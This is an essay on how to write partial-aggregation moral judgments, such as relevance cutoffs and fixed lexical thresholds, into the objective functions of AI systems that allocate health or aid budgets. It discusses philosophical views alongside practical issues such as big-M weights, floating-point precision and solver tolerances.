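# Encoding Partial Aggregation in the Objectives of AI Systems That Allocate Benefits

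## The judgments to be encoded and the allocation problem

Partial aggregation is a family of views in moral philosophy on which small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to one person in some choices but not in others. This matters in practice for anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system to distribute medical treatment, aid or other benefits among a large population, because the system needs an objective or a decision rule. The simplest objective, a sum of the benefits to everyone affected, adds up small benefits in every choice.

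Two choices illustrate partial aggregation. In the first, a rescuer can save one person from death or a larger number of people from paralysis. In the second, the rescuer can save one person from death or spare some number of people a mild headache. As Tomlin (2017) observes in *On limited aggregation*, many people think that enough cases of paralysis would justify letting the one person die, but that no number of headaches would. The ailments vary by author. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, uses being permanently bedridden and a very minor harm, while Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, uses paralysis and migraine. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé judge that one should prevent 1,000 full-body paralyses rather than one death.

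*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) presents the version closest to an automated allocator's situation. A manager in a public health system has fixed resources and must fund exactly one of two interventions. One would prevent a young adult's death from appendicitis. The other would prevent N cases of paraplegia or, in the companion case, N day-long headaches. Voorhoeve asks whether any N is large enough to justify funding treatment of the lesser ailment, and answers yes for paraplegia and no for headaches. The limited survey evidence suggests that a substantial share of people accept both judgments.

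The second judgment also applies when no one's life is at stake. In T. M. Scanlon's transmitter-room case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has had an accident in a broadcasting station and is receiving agonising electric shocks. Someone can free him by turning off the power, but countless viewers would then miss the end of the World Cup final. Bourguignon and Mossé report the common reaction that one should save Jones however many people are watching. So an encoding that treats only lives as special and adds up everything else would still get Jones's case wrong.

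### Claims, strength and three positions

A claim is a person's moral call on a benefit that the allocator could give them. It need not be a right, and a person with nothing at stake has no claim. Claims compete when no available option satisfies all of them. On Voorhoeve's account, a person's claim is stronger the more help would raise their well-being and the worse off they would be without it. Neither factor takes absolute priority, so someone moderately well off who would gain a lot can have a stronger claim than someone badly off who would gain a little.

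Full aggregation is the view that enough small claims can always outweigh a large one. Utilitarians accept it, and so do standard prioritarians, who give extra but finite weight to benefits for the badly off. Voorhoeve points out that some number of headaches can still outweigh a death under this weighting, though the number is higher. Alastair Norcross defended this consequence in a 1997 article on headaches and human lives. Joe Horton, who published *Always Aggregate* in 2018, uses cases of risk in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

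The opposite extreme is the view that one should always satisfy the strongest claim, however many people are on the other side. The best-known sceptic about aggregation is John Taurek, who in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) doubted that numbers matter in themselves even when the harms are equal. The maximin principle, which always improves the position of the worst off, also gives priority to preventing the death in both of Voorhoeve's cases. Tomlin finds it implausible to refuse all aggregation, because one would then have to save one person's life even if that meant leaving a billion others to be paralysed.

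Partial aggregation, which many authors call limited aggregation, lies between these. Weaker claims can add up to outweigh a stronger one only if they are not too much weaker. Scanlon calls a weaker harm "relevant" if it is close enough to the stronger one to count, and a relevance cutoff is the lowest ratio of strengths at which a weaker claim still counts against a stronger competing one. Frances Kamm, Scanlon, Larry Temkin, Voorhoeve and Victor Tadros have all defended some form of the idea, on different grounds. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* compares several of them, using a lost finger as the trivial harm and death as the serious one. Kamm holds that even considering the finger would disrespect the dying person. Tadros holds that the finger claim cannot ground a duty when someone else has a claim to be saved from death. Voorhoeve asks whether the person with the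 weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's life.

These philosophers disagree about how serious a harm must be to count as relevant. In some contexts Kamm denies that paraplegia is relevant to death, although she accepts that quadriplegia is, whereas Voorhoeve counts paraplegia as relevant. A designer encoding partial aggregation therefore has to choose a numerical threshold for relevance as well as the form of the objective.

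Some critics reject the headache judgment itself. John Broome and Michael Huemer think that the intuitions against aggregation are unreliable. The abstract of Mann's thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), describes one form of this objection, which is that people cannot imagine the vast numbers involved. This is a serious worry about thought experiments with billions of headaches, but it has less force at ten thousand, the population of a small town. A plain sum can start to favor relieving headaches over saving a life at that scale.

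### Better outcomes and required choices

Temkin's version of the view is about which outcomes are better. He thinks virtually everyone would judge it worse for fifty people to suffer quadriplegia than for almost any number to suffer a sprained finger. Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve instead write about whom one ought to save. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, likewise defends a theory of what we ought to do and sets aside the use of limited aggregation in a theory of the good.

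The difference matters to a designer. If a moral theory ranks outcomes from best to worst, the designer can assign higher numbers to better outcomes and have the system maximize that number. A theory of what one ought to do gives verdicts on choices instead, and there may be no number that the system could maximize to match those verdicts.

Even the theory of better outcomes can assign outcomes a number to maximise only if its ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Tomlin argues that anyone who applies the idea of relevance to the goodness of outcomes has to give up transitivity, and Temkin is prepared to consider doing so. So although Temkin's reading compares outcomes, as an optimiser needs, it may not give the optimiser anything to maximise.

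Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, explains the obstacle in terms of reasons. Curing a headache arguably counts in favour of an option when the alternative is to save a finger, but not when the alternative is to save a life. If the cure were a reason to choose the option over every alternative, it could be represented as added value for that option. A reason to choose the option over one particular alternative can't be represented this way, because the same cure would have to add value in one comparison and none in another.

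### The allocation problem

Let there be *n* people, a budget *B*, and a set *A* of feasible allocations, meaning those that cost no more than *B*. Each allocation *a* in *A* comes with a vector of benefits, *b*(*a*) = (*b*₁(*a*), …, *b*ₙ(*a*)), where *b*ᵢ(*a*) is the gain in well-being that person *i* gets from *a* compared with receiving nothing. If *w*ᵢ is the person's well-being without help, the strength of the claim that *a* satisfies is

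*s*ᵢ(*a*) = *f*(*b*ᵢ(*a*), *w*ᵢ),

where *f* rises with the benefit, falls as *w*ᵢ rises, and equals zero when the benefit is zero.

In the simplest case each person either gets a fixed treatment or does not. Person *i* then has a claim of fixed strength *s*ᵢ and a treatment cost *c*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system treats that person and 0 if it does not. A system built on the plain sum solves

maximise Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ subject to Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *B*,

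which computer scientists know as the knapsack problem.

The philosophers' standard cases cover a very small part of this problem. They usually have two options, and everyone who would benefit from a given option has the same claim. Tomlin doubts that conclusions from such cases carry over to health budgets. In Tomlin's example, a hospital trust has $1 million, two people need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need a headache pill at $0.001 each. The trust can afford to treat any two of these people, but not all of them. Voorhoeve defines competing claims as claims that cannot be jointly satisfied. Tomlin applies this definition to pairs, finds that no two claims compete, and concludes that Voorhoeve's rule as worded does not cover the case. The theory does apply if claims compete whenever the budget cannot cover the whole set, as in the definition above. That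 change does not settle how to measure relevance when a single allocation can mix operations with pills.

A designer can write a moral limit into this problem at three points. The first is the objective, a function *W* that gives each allocation a number; the system then picks the feasible allocation with the highest *W*. The second is a constraint, which removes allocations from *A* before the system maximises *W*, such as a ban on spending anything on headaches while a treatable patient is dying untreated. Voorhoeve describes his own view roughly as maximising the fulfilment of claims under the constraint that the claims are relevant. This constraint is unusual because the relevance of a claim depends on which other claims are present, whereas a budget limit stays the same when the options change.

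The remaining place to encode these judgments is the rule that picks from the menu, a function *C* that takes the whole set *A* and returns the allocations the system may choose. This is the most general form, since any objective defines such a rule (pick whatever scores highest). Rules defined this way satisfy contraction consistency, which means that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when rejected options are removed. A rule written directly for menus can violate that condition, and so can express verdicts that no single objective can, but it can also require more computation. Software can often find the maximum of *W* without listing the alternatives, whereas a rule that compares allocations pair by pair may need the full list. For *n* yes-or-no decisions, that list can have 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a million for 20 applicants.

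### Example strengths and the crossover number

We can use the relations Tomlin stipulates among three harms to see what each encoding does. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. Mild impairment is not relevant to death. Tomlin chose generic labels so that nobody would be distracted by the question of which real conditions fit them.

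The strengths in the table below fit those relations with a relevance cutoff of 0.1. The table also includes a headache. The strengths are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. The last column gives the crossover number under a plain sum, which is how many such claims it takes before the sum favours them over a single death.

| Claim against | Strength | Ratio to death | Crossover number against one death |
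|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Severe impairment | 11 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Mild impairment | 1.2 | 0.012 | 84 |
| Headache | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,001 |

Ten severe impairments total 110, just over the 100 of a death, and nine total 99. Ten mild impairments total 12, just over the 11 of a severe one, and nine total 10.8. The margins are deliberately thin because a rule's odd behaviour tends to show where one more claim can change the result. A mild claim is about 0.109 of a severe one, which is above the cutoff, but only 0.012 of a death, which is well below it.

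In a plain sum, 10,000 headaches count as much as one death, and 10,001 outweigh it. A system that serves ten million people will deal with numbers this large all the time. If one in a hundred has a headache on a given day, those 100,000 claims total 1,000, as much as ten deaths.

Costs can make the trade even starker. In Tomlin's hospital, the price of one operation buys 500 million pills, which have a combined strength of 5 million, compared with 100 for the operation. A system that maximises the plain sum would therefore buy every pill and fund neither operation. The result doesn't depend on pills costing only a tenth of a cent each. Given enough patients with headaches, the system would choose pills over an operation whenever the operation costs more than 10,000 times as much as a pill. If a pill costs ten cents, that means any operation above $1,000.

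Choosing different strengths can fix this for headaches alone. In a population of ten million, a headache strength below 0.00001 keeps all the headaches together below one death. The example includes mild impairment because this fix fails for it. Let *d*, *s* and *m* be any strengths for death, severe impairment and mild impairment. If ten severe impairments outweigh a death, then 10*s* > *d*, and if ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, then 10*m* > *s*. Together these give 100*m* > *d*, so a hundred mild impairments outweigh a death, which partial aggregation forbids. No reweighting of a plain sum can therefore satisfy all of Tomlin's relations in a population with more than a hundred mild impairments to treat.

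Steuwer considers two less modest repairs. The first gives death infinite disvalue. No number of headaches can then outweigh a death, but no number of paralyses can either, and two deaths count as no worse than one. Enough headaches can also still outweigh one person's paraplegia or excruciating pain. The second repair caps the total value of preventing any one kind of harm, so that the value of preventing headaches approaches a fixed sum lower than the value of a life. Steuwer objects that the cap applies to serious harms too. Once enough people are saved from a severe disability, saving one more adds almost nothing, and a system with this objective would save *n* people from the disability and cure one headache instead of saving *n* + 1 people from the disability.

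## Fixed lexical thresholds

Giving death infinite weight fails because it leaves paralysis in the same category as headaches. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) propose a Threshold Approach, which sets a fixed line low enough that death, paralysis and the loss of limbs all fall above it. Claims above the line add up in the ordinary way, so enough people who would lose both legs can outweigh one death. Minor ailments such as liver spots fall below the line and never count against anything above it, however many people have them.

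A line of this kind is called a lexical threshold. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Unlike with a relevance cutoff, the side of the line a claim falls on depends only on the claim itself, not on the claims it competes with.

### Where the line falls

Liao and Lim base their threshold on Liao's theory of fundamental conditions. The theory starts from a set of basic activities, such as deep personal relationships, learning about the world, creative work and the appreciation of beauty. A good life must include at least one of these activities, but nobody needs all of them. Fundamental conditions are whatever human beings need to pursue these activities, including food, water, the capacity to think and the option of social contact.

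In health, the line separates conditions that impair the bodily functions that support these capacities from those that don't. Liao and Lim put the loss of a finger and a very bad flu above the line, and grazes, hangovers and broken fingernails below it. They think the line would fall in roughly the same place under other theories, such as Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities.

A mild headache falls below the threshold if it comes from eating ice cream too fast, and above it if it is a symptom of a brain tumour. A designer should be careful here, because each claim is a claim to a particular benefit. The tumour patient's claim to surgery belongs above the threshold. But if the system can offer only a painkiller, which does nothing for the tumour, the patient's claim to the painkiller seems to belong below the threshold, with the ice-cream eater's.

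The table uses the example strengths to show which of three relations from Tomlin a fixed line can reproduce as it is set lower.

| Line drawn between | Ten severe outweigh a death | Ten mild outweigh a severe | No number of mild outweighs a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and severe impairment | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Severe and mild impairment | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Mild impairment and headache | Holds | Holds | Fails: 84 are enough |

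Every placement of the line breaks one relation, and adding more lines doesn't help. If severe impairment shares a tier with death, and mild impairment shares a tier with severe impairment, then mild impairment shares a tier with death. Relevance in Tomlin's example isn't transitive. Liao and Lim would object to the example because they find "mild impairment" too abstract and think states of health can differ in kind as well as in degree. Still, anyone who accepts all three relations can't encode them with fixed lines. In what follows, death and severe impairment form the upper tier, and mild impairment and headache form the lower.

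### The rule as an optimisation

Let *U*(*a*) be the total strength of the upper-tier claims that allocation *a* satisfies, and *L*(*a*) the total strength of the lower-tier claims. The system then solves two problems:

1. Find *U*\*, the highest value of *U*(*a*) among the feasible allocations.
2. Among the allocations with *U*(*a*) = *U*\*, choose one with the highest *L*(*a*).

Under this rule, Tomlin's hospital funds both operations and buys no pills if it has $1 million to spend. With $1.2 million, it funds both operations and spends the remaining $200,000 on 200 million pills.

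The second step adds to the view that Liao and Lim prefer, which is that we may satisfy lower-tier claims but never have to. Someone who could cure either five or ten people of liver spots may do either. As an objective, this view is a sum in which every lower-tier claim has a weight of zero. It is easy to compute, but a system that maximised it could leave the $200,000 unspent while millions of people wanted a pill, without lowering its score. Most designers would want the second step for that reason.

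It has a drawback, though. Suppose the system can either save A's life and cure five people of liver spots, or save B's life and cure ten. The second step always picks B. Liao and Lim cite a case of Kamm's in which Albert loses all chance of rescue because saving Betty instead would also cure Collin's sore throat. Kamm thinks this is unfair to Albert. If a system gives every death a strength of 100, such ties would be routine.

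A designer could instead have the system draw lots between A and B, but this would violate separability, the condition that people equally affected by both options make no difference to the choice. Faced with the liver spots alone, the system would have to cure ten people rather than five, so adding one life to each side would change what it does. Liao and Lim use this dilemma to argue for stopping after the first step.

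### Why the choices stay consistent

Both versions rank allocations in one fixed order, and this gives them three properties that views with a relative cutoff struggle to keep.

The first is transitivity. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that applying complete and transitive criteria one after another always gives a complete and transitive ranking. To see why the ranking is transitive, suppose *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *b* at least as high as *c*. If no criterion separates *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*, all three tie. Otherwise, take the first criterion that separates either pair. All three tie on every earlier criterion. On this one, *a* does at least as well as *b* and *b* at least as well as *c*, with at least one strict difference, so *a* beats *c*.

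Contraction consistency also holds, as it does for any rule that picks the top of a fixed ranking. Liao and Lim show this by adapting a case of Norcross's in which the options are to save one life, to save a thousand people from losing both legs, or to cure a vast number of liver spots. If saving the thousand is right, it is still right when saving the one life is no longer an option, because the liver spots don't count in either situation.

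Separability holds because anyone equally affected by two allocations adds the same amount to *U* in both and the same amount to *L* in both, so the differences between the allocations don't change. Tomlin's case against relative cutoffs, in which adding equal groups to both sides reverses the choice, therefore can't arise here.

Liao and Lim claim only a dialectical advantage from this, and Mann, in a 2020 reply to Tomlin, argues that the comparative view's own logic is sound. For software, a transitive ranking also has a practical advantage, because a search can permanently discard an allocation as soon as it finds a better one.

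### Putting two tiers into one number

Most optimisers use a single score as their objective, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order over continuous quantities (recounted by Mandler).

To see why, suppose that some function *F* did so, and that *U* could take any value in a range. For each value *u*, *F*(*u*, 1) must be higher than *F*(*u*, 0), because the first allocation has more lower-tier benefit. The gap between these two scores contains at least one rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. The gaps for different values of *u* can't overlap, because any allocation with a higher *u* must score above every allocation with a lower one. Each value of *u* would therefore have its own fraction. But a continuous range contains more values than there are fractions, so *F* can't exist.

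One way around the result is to use a larger number system. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) shows that any lexicographic problem is equivalent to a single-objective problem if the weights can include infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than every positive real number. But ordinary solvers don't work with such numbers.

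The more common way is to notice that Debreu's result needs continuous quantities, and a computer can measure strengths in steps. If *U* changes only in steps of size *δ*, and *L* never exceeds *L*ₘₐₓ, the system can maximise

*F*(*a*) = *M* · *U*(*a*) + *L*(*a*), with *M* greater than *L*ₘₐₓ/*δ*.

Any improvement in the upper tier is then worth at least *M* · *δ*, which is more than the whole lower tier can be worth. As *δ* approaches zero, *M* must grow without limit.

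Operations researchers often use this device. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses such a weight to put completed repair time ahead of travel costs, and adds 1 to the computed weight to keep the order strict. Smaller weights sometimes work. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) reports that successive powers of 2 were enough on the test problems it solved within the time limit.

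However, a small weight is not guaranteed to work, and one that works today may stop working when conditions change. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) points out that in the standard results for linear problems, the weight depends on the numbers on the right-hand side of the constraints, which for an allocator include the budget.

If the weight *M* is too small, enough mild impairments can outweigh a severe one. With *M* at one million, a severe impairment contributes 11 million to the score and a mild one 1.2, so 9,166,667 mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. The system would look perfectly lexical in a town, which has too few people to reach that number, but in a country of 100 million people where one in ten has a mild impairment, the mild impairments would together outweigh a severe one.

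### Running out of digits

In a country with many claimants, the weight that would guarantee priority to the higher tier is very large. Suppose 100 million people have claims with strengths from 0.01 to 100, in steps of 0.01. The total for a tier can reach 10¹⁰, or 10¹² steps, so each tier needs about 10¹² distinguishable totals. A single score that keeps two tiers apart therefore needs about 10²⁴ distinguishable values.

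Standard double-precision numbers can't represent that many steps. O'Reilly's *Numbers* explains that JavaScript, which stores every number in this 64-bit format, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. That limit is too low by a factor of about 100 million. Near 10²⁴, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 134 million steps apart, so curing 60 million headaches could leave the computed score unchanged.

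Tighter bounds reduce the number of values the score needs, but not by enough. If lower-tier claims never exceed 1.2 and the budget covers at most a million upper-tier treatments, the score still needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ values, roughly 13,000 times too many. The score for a town of 50,000 would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ values, which would fit.

Even the town would need a weight above 6 million, and *Multiple Objectives*, part of the manual for the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi, warns that weights above one million can cause numerical trouble. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* calls the large weight "a common trick" and recommends either keeping *M* as small as possible or giving the solver the objectives in order of priority. A programmer can avoid these problems by storing *U* and *L* as separate exact integers and comparing them in turn, but this only works for allocations that the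 program has already found. Finding the best one among millions of combinations usually takes a solver.

### Solving the tiers in sequence

The alternative is to run the two steps as separate optimisations. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the general scheme. The solver optimises the most important objective, adds a constraint that holds it at its best value, optimises the next objective, and so on. Each round adds constraints, which makes the process computationally demanding. With two tiers there are only two rounds, but the second can be hard to solve because the solver must search among the combinations of treatments that reach *U*\* exactly.

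If the system distributes divisible goods such as water or cash, the problem may be a linear programme, in which case the solver can avoid adding a constraint in each round. After the first round, it checks each variable's reduced cost, which is the rate at which the objective would worsen if that variable moved away from its current limit. It then fixes the variables whose movement would worsen the objective and leaves the rest free. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) uses this method.

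Yes-or-no treatments make the problem a mixed-integer programme, so the solver's tolerance matters a great deal. The solver usually stops when its best solution is close enough to a proven bound on the optimum. *MIPGap parameter on Multiple Objectives*, an old user post on Gurobi's forum, gives the default relative gap as 10⁻⁴. According to Gurobi's manual, the second round accepts any solution within that gap of the bound. The formula allows this slack even if the first round has found the exact optimum.

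Suppose the first round finds an allocation that saves 100,000 lives, for an upper-tier total of 10 million. One part in ten thousand of that total is 1,000, or ten lives. The second round maximises only the lower tier, so it would give up those ten lives to cure one more headache. A plain sum would give them up only to cure more than 100,000 headaches. On default settings, a rule intended to give lives absolute priority could therefore give some lives less weight than a plain sum does.

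In *Multi-objective optimization*, another post on the same forum, a user reports such slippage in practice. The user set the permitted degradation of the first objective to 10⁻¹⁰, but the objective still worsened from 2021.126 to 2023.342, or about 0.1 percent. The permitted degradation and the gap are separate settings, and a designer has to tighten both. In the example, a relative gap below 10⁻⁹ would rule out the loss of even one step of 0.01, but the search would take longer.

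The choice of software matters too. IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* says that CPLEX by default restricts the second round of a mixed-integer problem to solutions that were optimal in the first. For linear programmes, Gurobi warns that users cannot work out from the tolerance setting how much the first objective might worsen. With any solver, a safeguard that takes little computation is to recompute *U* for the final allocation in exact arithmetic and reject the allocation if *U* is below the first round's result.

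### Claims close to the line

The oldest objection to a fixed threshold is that it treats nearly identical claims very differently. Liao and Lim discuss a one-inch cut just above the threshold and a 0.9-inch cut just below it. On their view, we should save one person from the longer cut rather than any number of people from the shorter one.

They reply that the two claims are less alike than they look. If the longer cut is above the threshold, it must affect some basic function. Perhaps it damages a muscle the person needs to move about, or is deep enough to risk a life-threatening infection. The shorter cut, however unpleasant, affects no basic function.

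I think this is a good reply for a system that assigns tiers by what a condition does to people, but a system that assigns them by strength alone can't use it. If every claim of 5 or more goes in the upper tier, a claim of 5.00 beats 100 million claims of 4.99, with no difference such as a damaged muscle to explain why. So a designer who relies on Liao and Lim's defence should store each claim's tier separately from its strength.

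The line also causes trouble for claims above it, which seems to me the more serious problem. Liao and Lim accept that enough inch-long cuts would outweigh a death, because both are above the line. If such a cut has a strength of 0.5, 201 of them are enough. Many people who refuse to trade a life for headaches would also refuse this trade. Raising the line would exclude the cuts, but enough cases of some slightly worse injury just above the new line would still outweigh a death.

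David Lefkowitz objects that any boundary on a continuous scale of harms will be arbitrary. Liao and Lim answer that the idea of a basic capacity to pursue a good life gives the boundary a principled basis even if its exact position is vague, just as red and orange are different colours although nobody can say exactly where one ends. They add that relative cutoffs are vague too, since someone has to decide how long a headache must last before it is relevant to a lifelong one. They also accept a fuzzy line, with cuts between half an inch and an inch and a half not definitely on either side.

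This seems fair as philosophy, but a program has to classify the one-inch cut, and a small doubt about classification can have a very large effect. If mild impairment is just above the line, 84 cases outweigh a death, whereas no number does if it is just below. A designer who is unsure where the line belongs could run the system with it in both places and send the allocations that differ to a human reviewer.

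Duration raises a related problem. It seems right to save one person from lifelong paralysis rather than any number of people from a minute of it, even though paralysis looks like an upper-tier harm. Liao and Lim reply that the cause matters. A minute of paralysis from a congenital muscle disease may be above the threshold, while a minute of sleep paralysis after a bad night is below it. They also suggest that a condition might cross the threshold only if it lasts long enough to interfere with basic activities. This second test is much easier to automate, because the system needs only the length of the episode and not its cause.

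### A lower tier that gets nothing

The rule's most important practical consequence is that the lower tier receives nothing while money could still meet an upper-tier need. If a health service covers ten million people and one in a thousand needs an upper-tier treatment costing $50,000, treating all 10,000 costs $500 million. With a smaller budget, the service spends nothing on mild impairments except any remainder too small to buy another upper-tier treatment.

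Suppose a million people have a mild impairment that costs $100 each to treat. Treating them all would cost $100 million and produce a lower-tier value of 1.2 million. The same money could instead treat 2,000 people with severe impairments, for a total value of 22,000. Under the rule, the money goes to the 2,000. It would still go to severe impairments if it could treat only one of those people, because the first step sets no limit on the cost per person. If the rule also counts small chances of upper-tier benefits, even a remote chance of one could take priority over treating the million.

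Liao and Lim consider a version of this objection. We could give a million people a million dollars each, which they would spend on luxuries because they already have all the fundamental conditions, or we could save one person from losing a limb. They accept that we should save the limb. They say their theory concerns what we are required to do, not what would be best, and that nobody is morally required to hand out money for luxuries.

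This is persuasive about luxuries, but less so about the rest of the lower tier. A public health service treats many complaints that leave people able to think, move and form relationships, and the people who pay for it expect it to. A designer could reserve part of the budget for such complaints. But a reserve of $1 million could otherwise pay for 20 upper-tier treatments, so anyone who sets one up accepts that some lower-tier benefits are worth more than some upper-tier ones.

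Ruan (2026) defends a similar view, "constrained pluralism", in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. It allows gains and losses to offset one another above agreed floors but rules out unlimited trade-offs between people, kinds of benefit and generations. In Ruan's example, a large gain in the convenience of entertainment should not automatically make up for the destruction of a community's basic health.

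Ruan's floor is a level of well-being, with free trade-offs allowed among people who are already above it. Liao and Lim instead sort claims by seriousness, and they want the most serious claims to be added up and weighed against one another. The two proposals agree when there is enough money to bring everyone up to the floor. When there isn't, a floor written as a hard constraint rules out every allocation, so the problem has no solution. Ruan's framework is deliberately conceptual and has no formula for this case. The two-step objective would satisfy the largest total of upper-tier claims that the budget allows.

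Ruan adds that the people affected should take part in setting the floors and be able to contest them, a procedural requirement that Liao and Lim don't discuss. For an automated allocator, that would mean publishing the list of upper-tier conditions and giving applicants a way to challenge the tier their condition is assigned to.

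## Weighted sums with a relevance cutoff

A fixed line can't reproduce Tomlin's example because it gives mild impairment the same standing in every choice. With a relative cutoff, mild impairment can count against severe impairment but not against death. The best-known rule of this kind is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve proposed in 2014 and later restated in five clauses. The first three define a claim, competition and strength, as given earlier. Under the fourth, a claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it. The fifth requires the allocator to choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength, so the rule would be a plain weighted sum without the fourth clause.

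### The limits of self-concern

Voorhoeve's rationale for Aggregate Relevant Claims combines two ways of treating people as equals. On the aggregative approach, satisfying *N* equal claims is *N* times as important as satisfying one. On the non-aggregative approach, which Voorhoeve takes from Thomas Nagel, we compare two people's claims at a time and the stronger claim always takes priority, so numbers never matter. Aggregate Relevant Claims maximises the total, as in the aggregative approach, but excludes claims so weak that satisfying them would depart too far from the non-aggregative one.

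Voorhoeve sets the cutoff by asking us to imagine being the person with the weaker claim, and caring as much about our own well-being and as little about strangers as morality permits. If we could still put our own claim ahead of the strongest competing one, our claim is relevant.

Suppose P is about to become paraplegic and a stranger has a terminal illness. P can pay for only one cure, and nobody else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but P may choose to avoid paraplegia instead, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache isn't relevant, because P may not let the stranger die to avoid one. Steuwer uses the same test to explain why headache sufferers have no complaint when an allocator saves a life instead of curing their headaches. Even the sufferers, who may favor themselves to some extent, would not have been permitted to put their own headaches first.

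John Halstead objects that one could adjust the two approaches in endless ways until they fit the desired judgments. Voorhoeve replies that the judgments are part of the evidence for a moral principle. In a 2015 online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 64 percent accepted both the paraplegia and the headache judgments, while 4 percent would aggregate in both cases. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

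Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects more specifically that the test implies a spurious correlation between favouring aggregation and egoism. The more morality lets people favour themselves over strangers, the smaller the claims that can pass the test, so the cutoff falls and more claims add up. How far people may favour themselves is an odd basis for a public allocator's cutoff, since the allocator has no interests of its own to favour. Some defenders of relevance also reject the test. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, reports that Kamm does not measure relevance from the weaker claimant's perspective, and that Tadros thinks the limit is morally basic. The formula below needs only a number for the cutoff, so a designer can use it without settling this dispute.

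### The formula and its anchor

In a choice between two options, let *A* be the set of claims that only the first option satisfies, and *B* the set that only the second satisfies. The score of the first option is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, summed over the claims in *A*, where *r*ᵢ = 1 if *s*ᵢ ≥ *c* · *t*ᵢ, and *r*ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here *s*ᵢ is the strength of claim *i*, *c* is the relevance cutoff, and *t*ᵢ is the strength of the anchoring claim, against which the system measures claim *i*. With a cutoff of 0.1, a mild impairment (1.2) has a weight of 1 against a severe impairment (11) and 0 against a death (100). This weighting satisfies all three of Tomlin's relations, which no fixed weight could do.

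The formula does not specify which claim is the anchor. Voorhoeve considers only cases in which the claims to an option are all relevant or all irrelevant. Tomlin shows that "strongest competing claim" has two readings when one side includes claims of different strengths.

Under the first, Anchor by Strength, the system measures every claim against the strongest claim on either side. This is easy to compute because one pass over the data finds the strongest claim in the batch, which fixes every weight. The system then drops all claims below a tenth of that strength and maximises a plain sum of the rest, which is the ordinary knapsack problem with fewer claims.

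On the second reading, Anchor by Competition, the system measures each claim against the strongest claim on the other side. An option's score therefore depends on which rival it is compared with, so a program can't compute the score once and reuse it.

The table gives the totals for *A* and *B* under each rule, and the winner.

| *A* against *B* | Anchor by Strength | Anchor by Competition |
|---|---|---|
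| One death against ten severe | 100 to 110: *B* | 100 to 110: *B* |
| The same, with ten mild added to each side | 100 to 110: *B* | 112 to 110: *A* |
| 100 mild against ten severe | 120 to 110: *A* | 120 to 110: *A* |
| The same, with one death added to *A* | 100 to 110: *B* | 220 to 110: *A* |

### Equal additions that reverse a choice

The first two rows show Tomlin's two-stage case. Under Anchor by Competition, adding ten mild impairments to each side reverses the choice. The ten in *A* compete with severe impairments, so they count and raise *A*'s total to 112. The ten in *B* compete with a death, so they don't count, and *B* stays at 110.

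Tomlin thinks this breaks a principle that supporters of relevance should accept, which he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims. It requires an allocator to give equally strong claims equal weight in deciding whom to save. The cutoff can even make a stronger claim count for less than a weaker one. If ten people in *B* had a somewhat worse condition, giving them claims of strength 5, those claims would still count for nothing, while the weaker claims in *A* would count in full.

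The numbers of mild impairments don't have to be equal either. With nine in *A* and a billion in *B*, the totals are 110.8 and 110, so the allocator should save one person from death and nine from mild impairment, leaving ten people with severe impairments and a billion with mild ones.

Voorhoeve and Kamm often defend relevance as a matter of respect for the person with the most at stake. Tomlin argues that this defence fails here. Before the additions, the allocator could, without disrespect, let the dying person die for the sake of the ten with severe impairments. It is hard to see how saving the same ten and a billion others could be disrespectful.

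In one sense, Anchor by Competition satisfies separability. Someone whom both options would treat has nothing at stake, so they have no claim and can't affect the choice. But it violates a broader form of separability, which also requires equal groups of claims on opposite sides to cancel out, as they always do in a sum with fixed weights.

### Mann's defence

Mann defends Anchor by Competition in the 2020 reply to Tomlin. Mann's 2022 article holds that a strong claim can outweigh a weak one, in which case both still have force, or disable it, in which case the weak claim gives no reason at all to choose the option that would satisfy it. On this account, a weak claim is disabled when choosing that option would leave a sufficiently stronger claim unmet.

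In the two-stage case, choosing *B* means letting someone die, so the mild claims in *B* don't count. Choosing *A* leaves no one worse off than the people with severe impairments, so the mild claims in *A* still count. The allocator applies the same test to everyone, but the results differ because the mild claims in the two groups are up against different competing claims.

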